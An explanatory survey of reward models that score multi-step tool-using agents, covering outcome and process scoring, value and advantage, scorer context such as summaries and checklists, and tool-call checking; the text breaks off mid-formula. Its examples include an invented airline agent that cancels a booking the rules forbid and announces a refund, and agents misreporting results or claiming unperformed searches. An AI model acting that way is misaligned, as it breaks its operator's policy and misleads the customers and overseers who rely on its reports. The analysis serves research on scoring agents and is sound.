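# Reward models that score multi-step tool-using agents

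## The agent loop and what it means to score it

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. It can search the web, run code, query a database or write to a customer, and it works through a task by choosing one action after another until it marks the task as finished or something stops it. A reward model is a second model that scores the record of that work. Developers sometimes prompt a general language model to do the scoring without special training, and they usually call it a judge. Developers keep the attempts that score well and train agents towards higher scores, so a bad action that scores well tends to become more common.

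### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that most current agents follow. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, then an action such as a search query. Software outside the model carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the cycle repeats. Reasoning changes nothing in the outside world, so it returns no result. In the question-answering experiments, the agent could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. The finish action is an early example of a finish signal, which an agent uses to declare its work done. One variant also cut the agent off if it had not answered within seven steps on one dataset or five on another. This is truncation, an ending imposed from outside the agent. In a manual review of failed attempts, searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the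 failures on one dataset. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a general-purpose personal agent, still uses the same loop as its technical foundation.

The record that builds up has a standard notation. Before the agent chooses action $a_t$, it has seen

$$h_t = (\text{task}, a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where each $o$ is a tool result (reinforcement learning calls it an observation). Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, use this form for data-analysis agents. They write the reasoning before each action as a separate symbol and then count reasoning, action and result together as one step. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, folds the reasoning into $a_t$, because the model produces both as a single string of text. That makes for shorter formulas. Counting starts at zero, so $a_0$ and $o_0$ make up the first step, and the full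 record from the task to the end is a run, or trajectory.

The order of events matters for scoring because the agent picks $a_t$ knowing only $h_t$, before $o_t$ arrives, while anyone who scores the step later can also see $o_t$.

### An airline assistant

Take an invented airline assistant with the instruction to cancel a customer's booking if the fare rules allow it, and otherwise to offer a change of flight. In Run A it takes five steps:

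1. It looks up the booking.
2. It queries the fare rules, and the query times out.
3. It queries again and learns that customers may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. That window has closed.
4. It cancels anyway.
5. It finishes by announcing a refund.

Run B has the same first three steps. In its fourth and last, the assistant refuses the cancellation and offers a change.

Researchers test agents on tasks much like this one. *τ-bench* (2024) has an agent talk to a simulated customer and work with a company database under a written policy. It computes the reward at the end from the state of the database and the agent's messages. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes 50 airline cases adapted from a successor of that benchmark. An agent passes a case only if the database ends in exactly the state the correct actions would have produced and the agent has told the customer every required fact.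 Run A fails such a check because the booking is gone. Run B passes if its message contains the required facts.

A judge in *AppSci-Bench* also rates whether the agent followed policy, but that rating has zero weight in the score. An agent that never opened the fare rules and refused on a lucky guess could therefore get the same full score as Run B.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished run, while a process reward model scores each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both for mathematics. Its outcome model takes a question and a whole solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. Its process model takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step and returns the probability that the current step is correct. For an agent, $h_t$ replaces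 the question and earlier steps, and the current step includes its tool result. The unit being scored varies, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists reasoning steps, tool calls and dialogue turns among those that process-level models score.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) first compared the two approaches, using models trained on grade-school word problems with feedback either on the final answer or on the reasoning. The final answers were about equally accurate, with error rates of 23.5% and 22.3% without reward models, but the reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step for the best model that learned directly from final-answer correctness, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

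In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 step labels. They tested reward models by best-of-N, sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Their process model picked correct solutions to 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two large models were trained on different data, which confounds that comparison, but process supervision also did better when smaller models were trained on identical solutions.

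Later work narrowed the gap between outcome and process reward models. Human step labels are expensive, so some process models use automatic labels instead, but Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, noted that these had so far beaten outcome models by only 1–2%. The skills of judging outcomes and judging steps also overlap. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded solely for predicting whether a solution ends correctly also gets better at checking individual steps. For tool-using agents, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, found that language models that judge outcomes well also tend to judge steps well, but that adding step scores to outcome scores still improved best-of-N selection.

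Some current systems score both the whole run and each step. The phone-operating agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) learns from a run-level score that gives equal weight to the share of necessary sub-goals reached and to taking few unnecessary steps. Because a single score per run doesn't show which step was wrong, a judge also rates every action +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it was off course.

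Best-of-N uses scores to pick the best of several finished runs. During a run, a developer can have the agent propose several next actions and execute only the one that scores best. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with tool calls. Beam search keeps several partial runs and drops the lowest-scoring ones after every step. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from beam search in simulated shops, households and text games, but Choudhury considers it impractical for agents in general because nobody can list in advance the states that an outside system may return. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

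### Three meanings of a step score

A score of 0.7 on a step can mean that the step was probably correct, that the run will now probably succeed, or that the step made success more likely. The term "process reward model" covers models that estimate any of these three quantities.

*Correctness* is a judgement of the step on its merits. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake, then labelled every step after it incorrect. Fan and colleagues adapted step labels to tool use. A step scores +1 if it is right and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes breaking a policy. A failure the agent could not avoid, such as a valid address that leads to a dead page, scores 0. Later steps that depend on a mistake also score −1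 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

*Value* is the chance of final success if the agent carries on as it usually does. Written $V(h_t)$, it belongs to a point in the run; written $Q(h_t, a_t)$, it also takes in the action the agent has just chosen. *Advantage* is how much better that action is than the agent's average action at the same point. For a task that either succeeds or fails,

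$$Q(h_t,a_t)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t,a_t),\qquad V(h_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\,[\,Q(h_t,a)\,],$$

$$A(h_t,a_t)=Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t),$$

where the average in $V$ runs over the actions the agent might choose. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, call value "promise" and advantage "progress".

The training label determines which quantity a reward model predicts, and the model's name in the literature is an unreliable guide to it. The outcome model of Uesato and colleagues produced a number after every step, but its training label was whether the final answer was right, so the number estimates value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can train a process reward model by continuing from an intermediate point and recording how those continuations end. Such a model also predicts value.

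Some invented numbers for the airline assistant illustrate how much the quantities can differ. Suppose the rules query returns an answer 80% of the time. Once the assistant knows the rule, it correctly refuses 70% of the time and cancels the other 30%, so the value at that point is 0.70. After one timeout the value is 0.60, and after two it is 0.50. The first query then has a value of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68, and the second has a value of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66.

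| Step | Correctness | Value before the step, V | Value with the action, Q | Advantage, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1: look up the booking | +1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | +0.01 |
| A2, B2: query the rules (timeout) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.68 | +0.03 |
| A3, B3: query again (rule comes back) | +1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| A4: cancel anyway | −1 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| A5: announce a refund | −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
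| B4: refuse and offer a change | +1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

The forbidden cancellation scores badly on all three measures, but the refund announcement's scores differ. The announcement follows from the mistake, so its correctness label is −1, but its advantage is zero because the chance of success had already fallen to zero. Training on advantage alone would therefore not discourage the assistant from announcing such refunds.

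Value also has a weakness, which Setlur and colleagues illustrate with a beam search over mathematical solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. A search that ranks by value keeps the harmful step, because the chance of success is still higher after it, and drops the weak position from which the agent was making progress.

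Value and advantage also depend on which model is assumed to take the remaining steps. If the assistant always refused once it knew the rule, the value before step B4 would be 1.00 and the same refusal would have an advantage of zero. Setlur and colleagues encountered this problem in a more general form. A very capable model succeeds from almost anywhere, so hardly any step seems to matter when that model takes the remaining ones. They therefore measure advantage under a separate model, chosen so that its chances of success differ between good and bad steps.

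Researchers disagree about whether an agent's actions can be judged correct or incorrect. Xi and colleagues say that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. A wrong click on a website may do no harm if the agent presses the back button, and a necessary step can look like a wrong one, as when an agent has to leave the page where it wants to comment in order to log in. Fan and colleagues nonetheless got two annotators to agree on 89.1% of 8,509 agent steps. That is good agreement, but the annotators could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, and they needed the neutral label and the rule about dependent mistakes to reach it. So people can label correctness for tool use, but the labels depend partly on convention.

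Correctness labels are still worth keeping because value and advantage predict the result of the outcome check, so they miss whatever that check ignores. If the check gives no weight to policy compliance, a lucky guess about the fare rules doesn't lower the assistant's value estimate, but a correctness label can still mark the guess as a mistake.

### What tools change

In a mathematical solution, each new state is the previous text plus one more line. Choudhury contrasts this with agents, whose actions have uncertain effects in an environment that nobody has fully described. The amount of uncertainty depends on the setting. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the database tools of *τ-bench* as deterministic and attributes the randomness to the simulated customer's replies.

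If every action has one fixed result, the value before a step equals the Q score of the previous action, $V(h_t) = Q(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, so advantage is the difference between two consecutive Q scores. Setlur and colleagues use this shortcut for mathematics. Xi and colleagues apply it to agents, stating that transitions in their setting are deterministic. The shortcut gives the wrong advantage when a tool unexpectedly times out. The assistant's second query has a true advantage of 0.66 − 0.60 = +0.06, but the shortcut gives 0.66 − 0.68 = −0.02. This penalizes the retry for the tool's failure, and an agent trained on that score would learn to retry less.

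Some actions also can't be undone. Fan and colleagues give the examples of emails an agent has sent and files it has deleted. A wrong line in a proof, by comparison, does no damage once the solver strikes it out. The forbidden cancellation can't be undone either if the airline has since sold the seat. In any case, noticing a mistake late often helps little. In a pilot study by Li and colleagues, 95% of failed runs could not be recovered by going back one step, and 76% still could not be recovered by going back four. The decisive mistake usually came well before the end. Li and colleagues therefore argue for estimating the value of a tool call before it runs.

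Finally, the agent cannot see all of its environment. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state changes with each action but the agent observes only part of it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, the agent sees the dialogue, the tool results, and the instructions and tool descriptions available to it, but not the underlying records, the customer's private instructions or the criteria for success. For this reason, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) has the agent act on the history $h_t$ in place of the state.

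The airline's fare rule was in force from the start of both runs, but it first appeared in the history at the third step. A refusal before then would have been correct, but only as a guess. A tool result can also look normal when a step has failed. In one case that Qiu and colleagues describe, an agent's code ran without error and saved a map, and the agent reported that the map showed a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads. The zone was missing from the image, but a process reward model that read the record marked the step correct.

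## What the reward model is shown of the run so far

A reward model can judge a step using only the information developers give it. For a short run, they can show it the whole record. Longer runs often don't fit in what a model can read at once, so developers also try replacing the full record with its last few steps, a running summary or a checklist. Each of these omits information, which can change the score.

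### Why the history stands in for the state

Like the agent, a scorer usually sees only what the tools return. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduces a process reward model for web agents, which receive a screenshot and a text list of the page's elements. Neither reveals everything behind the site. The latest page may not show what the agent learned earlier, so Xia and colleagues also use the history as the state. This recovers all the facts that tool results have revealed, but no others.

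A fact that never reached a tool result puts a limit on any scorer that reads only the record. If $s$ is the hidden environment state, the best available estimate of success averages over all the hidden states that fit the history:

$$Q(h_t,a_t)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid h_t)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t,s,a_t).$$

Suppose the airline assistant proposes to cancel a booking right after its first rules query has timed out, and the fare rules allow cancellation for 40% of bookings that look like this one. The best score the reward model can give is 0.4, even though each cancellation is either allowed or forbidden. Its average squared error can't fall below 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, however capable it is. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar lower bound for robot reward models that see only the instruction and the current camera image.

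Developers could give the scorer the hidden fare rule, which would improve its predictions. But the scorer would then rate a blind refusal above a sensible second query, because the refusal is certain to pass, and an agent trained on those scores would learn to guess.

### Run A before the fourth step

In Run A, the assistant is about to cancel a booking that the rules no longer allow it to cancel. Suppose the lookup in step 1 showed that the customer booked three days ago. To recognize the error, the scorer needs both that date and the 24-hour rule from step 3.

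| Representation | What the scorer reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The task; the lookup with the date, seat and passenger details; the timeout; the 24-hour rule | Nothing relevant, but it has to connect two facts that are two steps apart |
| Last step | The second query and the 24-hour rule | The booking date |
| Last two steps | The timeout, the second query and the 24-hour rule | The booking date |
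| Running summary | "Booked three days ago. Cancellation only within 24 hours. First rules query timed out." | Any way to check the summary against the original results |
| Checklist | Booking found: yes. Fare rules checked: yes. Request settled: in progress. | The date and the content of the rule |

A window of four steps would cover this whole run, but in a longer run the date would fall outside it too. The checklist has a worse problem, because cancelling is forbidden but looks like progress, since it would settle the request. A better item would be "cancelled only if the rules allow it", although the scorer would still need the rules in its input.

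### The full history and the last few steps

The full history leaves nothing out, but its length causes problems. In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a web-search agent that could read 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Its successful attempts mostly fit within that limit, while failed attempts often exceeded it. A reward model with the same limit would therefore often miss part of the record in failed attempts, where it most needs to find mistakes.

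Even when the whole record fits in the reward model's input, the model may miss a fact needed to score the run. Zhang and colleagues tested five reward models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task, such as moving blocks to a mat and back. Their average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and even models that had the entire history misjudged progress. Errors fell by 77–82% when the researchers replaced the overall instruction with one for the current subtask that included the relevant earlier fact.

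That is an upper bound on what better context can do, because the researchers wrote the context by hand, marked where each subtask began and ended, and placed each estimate at the subtask's true position in the task. When the models had to continue from their own previous estimates, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%. The models were also reading video, so the result applies to text-based agents only by analogy.

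Showing the reward model only the last few steps keeps its input short. This should work when each action depends mainly on the latest result, as when an agent corrects a misspelled search. It fails when a decision depends on something the agent read much earlier, and nothing in the input indicates that an important fact has been cut.

### A running summary: PRInTS

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, trained a small model to write a running summary for search agents and to score their next steps. The agent still reads its full history, and only the scorer works from the summary. With $q$ for the question, $c_t$ for the summary, $z_t$ for the agent's reasoning and $o_{t-1}$ for the latest tool result, each update has the form

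$$c_t=\text{Summarize}(q,\,c_{t-1},\,o_{t-1},\,z_t,\,a_t).$$

The result of action $a_t$ enters the summary at the next update. The model is prompted to record confirmed knowledge, remaining uncertainty, abandoned hypotheses, earlier tool calls, the current hypothesis and the current tool call. It must keep the previous summary's content unless something contradicts or replaces it, and it must not fill gaps with inferences.

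The reward model scores a proposed step before its action runs. It reads the question, the previous summary, the latest tool result, and the proposed reasoning and action. It then writes criteria that suit the problem, followed by an analysis and a score between −4 and 4.

The score is meant to predict *information gain*, the change in the agent's chance of reaching the correct answer. To measure it for the training data, Lee and colleagues had an agent continue from each step $M=8$ times and recorded the share of correct final answers, $p_t$. The gain is

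$$g_t=(p_t-p_{t-1})\times \frac{M}{2}.$$

In one example, the agent had to find out where the director of a 2020 Frank Zappa documentary took part in an event in July 1965. The agent suspected that the director was too young to have done so. In one candidate step, it searched for his birth date, which raised the share of correct answers from 0.50 to 0.875, a gain of +1.5. In another, it assumed that the question was faulty and searched for a film premiere instead, which lowered the share from 0.50 to zero, a gain of −2.0.

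Each $p_t$ estimates the Q score of a step, so the gain is a scaled difference between two consecutive Q scores. The same shortcut penalized the airline assistant's retry, and it can make a step look bad because the previous search happened to return nothing. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between two candidates from the same point, because both gains subtract the same $p_{t-1}$.

Training uses such comparisons as well as the scores themselves. For each of 2,294 pairs of alternative steps, the model earns one reward for predicting the gain accurately and another for ranking the better step higher. If $\hat g$ is the predicted gain and $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the measured gains of the better and worse step, the total reward is

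$$r=\left(1-\frac{|g-\hat g|}{M}\right)+w\,r_c,\qquad w=\frac{g^+-g^-}{M},$$

where $r_c$ is the average result of the comparisons, with +1 for a correct ranking and −1 for a wrong one. The weight $w$ reduces the influence of close pairs, whose order may be down to chance. For the Zappa pair it is 3.5/8, or about 0.44. Training on the score reward alone gave an average accuracy of 44.2% in a test on two question-answering benchmarks, and the comparison reward alone gave 43.1%. The weighted combination reached 47.2%.

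In use, the agent proposes four next steps and executes the one that PRInTS scores highest. Across three benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, from 29.5% to 38.8%. A specialized search agent improved from 62.9% to 66.8%.

Lee and colleagues also varied what they showed the scorer. They tested this on FRAMES, which covers fact-finding and reasoning, and on the two easier levels of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The table includes the agent's results without a scorer for comparison.

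| Scorer's view of the run | FRAMES | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 49.3 | 35.1 | 23.7 | 36.0 |
| Last step | 56.3 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 42.2 |
| Last two steps | 61.0 | 44.5 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| Last four steps | 57.0 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 39.9 |
| Full history | 55.7 | 38.5 | 24.4 | 39.5 |
| Running summary | 58.7 | 49.6 | 33.3 | 47.2 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.*

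The summary beat the full history by 7.7 points on average. Showing the scorer two steps worked better than showing it one, but showing it four steps or the full history lowered accuracy again, which fits the paper's explanation that long histories distract the scorer.

The average makes the summary's lead look more secure than it is. On FRAMES, showing the scorer the last two steps worked better than showing it the summary. The two GAIA levels make up two-thirds of the average, even though at most 103 questions came from GAIA and 300 came from FRAMES. Lee and colleagues also don't report whether they retrained the scorer for each type of input. If they gave raw histories to a scorer trained on summaries, some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar format. The comparison is good evidence for PRInTS as a complete system, but weaker evidence that summaries are generally the better input.

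### A checklist of subgoals

Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction into a checklist. In the training data, easy tasks typically have three or four items and harder ones four or five. The items are deliberately broad. A single "filtering" item can cover several filter settings, so that an agent doesn't lose credit for the order in which it applies them.

For each proposed action, the model reads the instruction, the checklist, the current page and the action. It writes some feedback and then judges each item "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to these answers. With $L$ items,

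$$r(o,a)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big].$$

If a three-item list has one completed item, one in progress and one not started, and the model is certain of each item's status, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Kim and colleagues average this score over several generated responses.

The researchers first tested whether reward models could pick the correct action from five candidates at each point in a run. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the larger Web-Shepherd model chose correctly at every step in 85% of runs. GPT-4o-mini, a general model prompted as a judge, did so in 5% of runs without a checklist and 15% with one. GPT-4o scored 15% with or without the checklist. All the WebArena percentages are multiples of five, which suggests a sample of about 20 runs.

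In a larger test, an agent carried out 165 tasks, executing the best-scoring of five proposed actions at each step. The agent, also based on GPT-4o-mini, succeeded on 23.6% of tasks without a scorer. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, success fell to 15.8% without a checklist but rose to 24.2% with one. With Web-Shepherd, it reached 34.5%. The checklist therefore made GPT-4o-mini's scoring roughly neutral instead of harmful, and most of the gain over the unaided agent came from using the trained model, Web-Shepherd.

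Kim and colleagues identify three common errors in Web-Shepherd. It sometimes misjudges what an action will do, for example by giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. It also misreads the current state when it fails to account for earlier actions, so the agent repeats work. This is a natural risk of the design because the scoring formula includes the current page and the proposed action but none of the earlier steps. The third error is inventing checklist items, such as a filtering step on a site that has no filters, so an agent could lose points for failing to do something impossible.

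A fixed checklist also can't account for what the agent will discover, which may matter more in research tasks than in shopping. When Lee and colleagues used Web-Shepherd to guide Qwen3-32B on search questions, average accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. But Kim and colleagues had trained Web-Shepherd on web navigation, a very different task, so the small gain is evidence of poor transfer more than of a flaw in checklists.

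### What a summary can hide

The quality of a summary of the run depends on which model writes it. Wu and colleagues studied this with ReSum, in which agents restart from summaries. When the record nears the length limit, a separate model summarizes it, and the agent continues from only the original question and the summary. Before any extra training of the agents, this improved accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over stopping at the limit.

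The results depended heavily on the summarizer, and a bad summary can be worse than cutting off the start of the record. On a Chinese-language search benchmark, the smallest agent answered 8.2% of questions when it had to stop at the limit and 13.2% when it kept only the latest 22,000 tokens. It answered 6.9% with summaries from a general 30-billion-parameter model and 13.7% with summaries from a version of the same model trained to summarize searches. These experiments measured how well agents worked from summaries, but a scorer that reads summaries depends on the same information.

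Using a larger model to write the summaries doesn't by itself solve the problem. In one PRInTS experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the small model's summaries with those of Qwen3-32B, which is about eight times larger, and average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 42.9%. The drop may have come partly from the scorer, because they also left summarization out of its training in that test. They suggest that learning to summarize helps a model learn what matters for scoring.

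The summarizer's instructions can also cause it to omit evidence. The ReSum prompt tells it to leave out anything uncertain or unconfirmed. That keeps rumors out of the agent's context, but it could also remove a timeout, a failed search or a conflict between two sources. A scorer would then see a confident conclusion with no sign of the doubt behind it. Wu and colleagues also chose not to ask for a list of missing information, partly because it might get the agent stuck repeating checks. PRInTS, whose summaries are for a scorer, explicitly asks for the remaining uncertainty.

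Errors in a summary can also persist. Suppose a summary of Run A shortens "cancellation only within 24 hours" to "cancellation available". The next update starts from the shortened version, and once the original result is gone, nothing in the scorer's input contradicts it.

Some systems that condense the run keep the original evidence available. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes one that keeps the original run, replaces some items with pointers and uses the exact text when it can't be sure of recovering an item. The judge in *SeekJudge* (2026), which scores computer-use agents, starts from a condensed timeline and queries individual screenshots when the timeline isn't enough. For coding agents, *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) has the summarizer describe only visible actions and edits, without inferring whether they were correct.

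### Whether the scorer should read what the agent reads

Once an agent works from a summary of its run, the full record differs from the version the agent can still see. Which of the two the reward model should be shown depends on what its score is meant to measure.

To estimate value, the scorer needs the agent's current context, because that determines what the agent will do next. Before step 4 of Run A, the value was 0.70 because the assistant had the rule in its context. If a summary dropped the rule without replacing it, the value would fall to about 0.60, its level before the second query. A scorer that read only the full record would overestimate the assistant's chances.

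*FOCUS* (2026) offers a formal test for a compressed history. If $H_t$ is the full history, $Z_t$ the compressed one, $g$ the goal and $\tau_{t:T}$ the rest of the run, the compression should make these two distributions as similar as possible:

$$P(\tau_{t:T}\mid H_t,g)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\tau_{t:T}\mid Z_t,g).$$

A summary of the run should allow the same predictions about what happens next as the full history would. The reward model can then estimate value from it, provided the summary also keeps any earlier events that the final outcome check will count.

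A condensed record that lets the assistant continue its task may still be useless for judging whether its past steps were correct. Suppose the assistant reads a 24-hour rule that forbids cancelling a booking, then cancels it anyway. To continue, it needs to know that the booking is gone, but it may no longer need to know that it had read the rule. A scorer can't recognize the policy violation without that fact, so judging correctness requires the original record.

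The scorer needs both the summary and the full record to work out where a mistake came from. Cancelling was reasonable if the summary wrongly listed cancellation as available, but it was the assistant's fault if the summary had the rule right. A scorer that reads only the summary would miss an error in it, and one that reads only the full record would attribute the mistake to the assistant in both cases.

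Training methods that rely on the final outcome don't separate the two either. When Wu and colleagues trained agents to work with ReSum, they based a single advantage on each run's final answer and applied it to every segment of the run. In *RECAP* (2026), where the agent writes its own summaries and keeps the task and its last few steps, the final reward covers both actions and summaries. The paper points out that this gives only indirect and noisy feedback on any one summary. If a reward model saw only those summaries, training would also favor whatever wording earned a high score, accurate or not.

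PRInTS has the opposite mismatch. Its agent reads more than its scorer does, but the scores still improve the agent's choices, so a scorer doesn't need the same input as the agent to be useful. For long runs, it is sensible to give the scorer the agent's current context and let it look up the original results.

### The agent's own reasoning

The record also contains the agent's explanations of what it is doing. Xia and colleagues tested how much these explanations matter to AgentRM, a reward model that learns to predict value. AgentRM's normal input contains the reasoning, actions and tool results so far, except the result of the latest action. They added parts to this input or removed parts from it, and measured the average task score when AgentRM chose the best of five runs.

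| Input | Overall | Science tasks | Text adventures | Mazes | Tool queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 61.5 | 50.1 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| With the latest result added | 62.0 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Without tool results | 61.2 | 43.4 | 23.4 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| Without reasoning | 61.1 | 48.7 | 32.1 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Actions only | 58.3 | 45.7 | 22.1 | 44.0 | 83.2 |

*The overall figure covers nine tasks, weighted by the size of their test sets.*

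Xia and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on actions, and that reasoning and results partly make up for each other. But the effects differ widely between tasks, which the overall average doesn't show. Without tool results, scores fell by almost 7 points on both the science tasks and the text adventures. The maze scores are all multiples of four, which suggests there were about 25 mazes, so the large drop to 44.0 may come from only nine of them.

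Actions alone were enough for tool queries, perhaps because actions often reveal earlier results. If an agent puts a customer number into its second query, the first query probably returned that number. But actions don't reveal enough for every decision. Runs A and B have the same first three actions, and those actions don't show whether the assistant may cancel. A scorer that didn't see the results could only learn which choice usually succeeds.

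Seeing the agent's reasoning can help a reward model distinguish a careful decision from a lucky one. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the agent had to name the composer of a song that a rooster and a hamster perform in separate animated videos. In one candidate step, the agent named a composer from memory and claimed to have confirmed it with "a quick search in my mind". PRInTS gave that step −2.0. In another, the agent said it didn't know and proposed a real search, and PRInTS gave that step +2.0.

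The same caution can lower the score of a correct answer. On another question, the agent correctly guessed "mice", but PRInTS marked the answer down because the agent had no clear evidence for it. The agent then kept searching. Lee and colleagues note that such delays can push a run past its step limit.

The agent's reasoning is a claim that can be false. Before step 4, the agent might write, "The customer booked this morning, so we can cancel." A scorer with the full history can check this against the booking date. A scorer that sees only the last two steps cannot, and the reasoning may make the forbidden cancellation look justified. If the scorer sees a summary instead, the summarizer might have recorded the false claim as fact. Labeling each statement in the summary as a tool result or the agent's conclusion would let the scorer treat the two differently.

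## Scoring one action together with its result

A reward model can score an action before the tool runs, in time to stop a bad one, but it then has to predict what the tool will do. If it scores the action after the result comes back, it can use that result, but the score comes too late to prevent harm from an action that has, for example, already cancelled a booking.

### What waiting for the result adds

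For a model that estimates value, the two scores are closely related. Before the tool runs, the model estimates $Q(h_t,a_t)$. Once the result is back, it estimates the value of the longer history. The early score is the average of the later ones over all the results the tool might return:

$$Q(h_t,a_t)=\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid h_t,a_t)\,V(h_t,a_t,o).$$

The airline assistant's second rules query scores 0.66 before it runs, then 0.70 if it returns the rule or 0.50 if it times out again. The later score better predicts how the run will end, but it also depends on whether the tool happens to respond. This chance variation averages out over many runs, but it can distort any single comparison between two actions.

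The scorer can use the result as evidence about the action without penalizing the agent for something it couldn't have known, so a correctness score doesn't have to depend on luck.

| Question | Before the tool runs | Once the result is back |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the right tool? | Usually clear from the task and the tool descriptions | Clear, unless the result is misleading |
| Are the arguments right? | Clear if the task or an earlier result contains the correct values | An error or another customer's details can expose a wrong value |
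| Is the call redundant? | Clear if the scorer can see the earlier steps | The same |
| Did the call work? | Only a prediction | Usually clear, but some failures produce normal-looking results |
| Was a failure the agent's fault? | Not yet known | Often clear from the error message |
| Did the agent read the result correctly? | Not yet known | Only the next step shows it |

The last row follows from how a run divides into steps. The agent interprets a result in the reasoning that opens its next step. In Run A, the fare rule comes back in the third step, so that step's score can't penalize the assistant for ignoring the rule. The assistant makes that mistake in the fourth step, where a scorer with the full history can catch it before the cancellation goes through.

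### Checking a single call

In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and a proposed call, and returns one number. They call it an outcome reward model, but it scores the correctness of the call itself, before any tool has run.

FC-RewardBench tests reward models that score tool calls. It is built from single-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use. Each of the 1,500 items in FC-RewardBench contains a request, a list of tools, a correct call and an incorrect call made by a language model. A reward model gets the item right if it gives the correct call the higher score. In one item, the incorrect call's only mistake is a player count of 5 where the request requires 6.

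| Error in the incorrect call | Items |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of functions | 245 |
| Missing optional parameter | 78 |
| Missing required parameter | 45 |
| Wrong parameter type | 43 |
| Unexpected parameter | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

A simple program could find missing required parameters, wrong types, unexpected parameters and bad formats by comparing the call with the tool's specification. These errors together make up 124 items, or about 8%. The program might also catch a function name that doesn't exist. A wrong value is harder to spot because the call is valid and the error is apparent only from the request.

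All six general language models that Agarwal and colleagues tried as judges chose the correct call more than 80% of the time. Reward models trained on human preferences for ordinary text were less consistent and generally did worse. ToolRM had the highest accuracy, although its largest version, with 14 billion parameters, is smaller than any of the judges, which had 70 to 685 billion.

The benchmark has no earlier tool results, so it doesn't test whether a reward model would notice a redundant call or a value copied wrongly from a previous step. ToolRM's training data does include 85,000 multi-turn examples. But Agarwal and colleagues counted any call that differed from the reference as incorrect, so the model may have learned to reject some valid alternatives.

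A developer who wants to block bad calls also needs to know what score is too low. ToolRM learns from pairs of calls, and comparisons determine only the difference between two scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. This makes zero a natural starting threshold, though a developer would still have to check it on the agent's own calls.

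Another project, also called ToolRM, trained a model to compare calls in longer conversations. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, first graded calls with a fixed rule. A response scores zero if it makes the wrong number of calls or repeats an identical one. Otherwise, each of the $N$ reference calls is matched with the most similar proposed call to the same tool, and the score is

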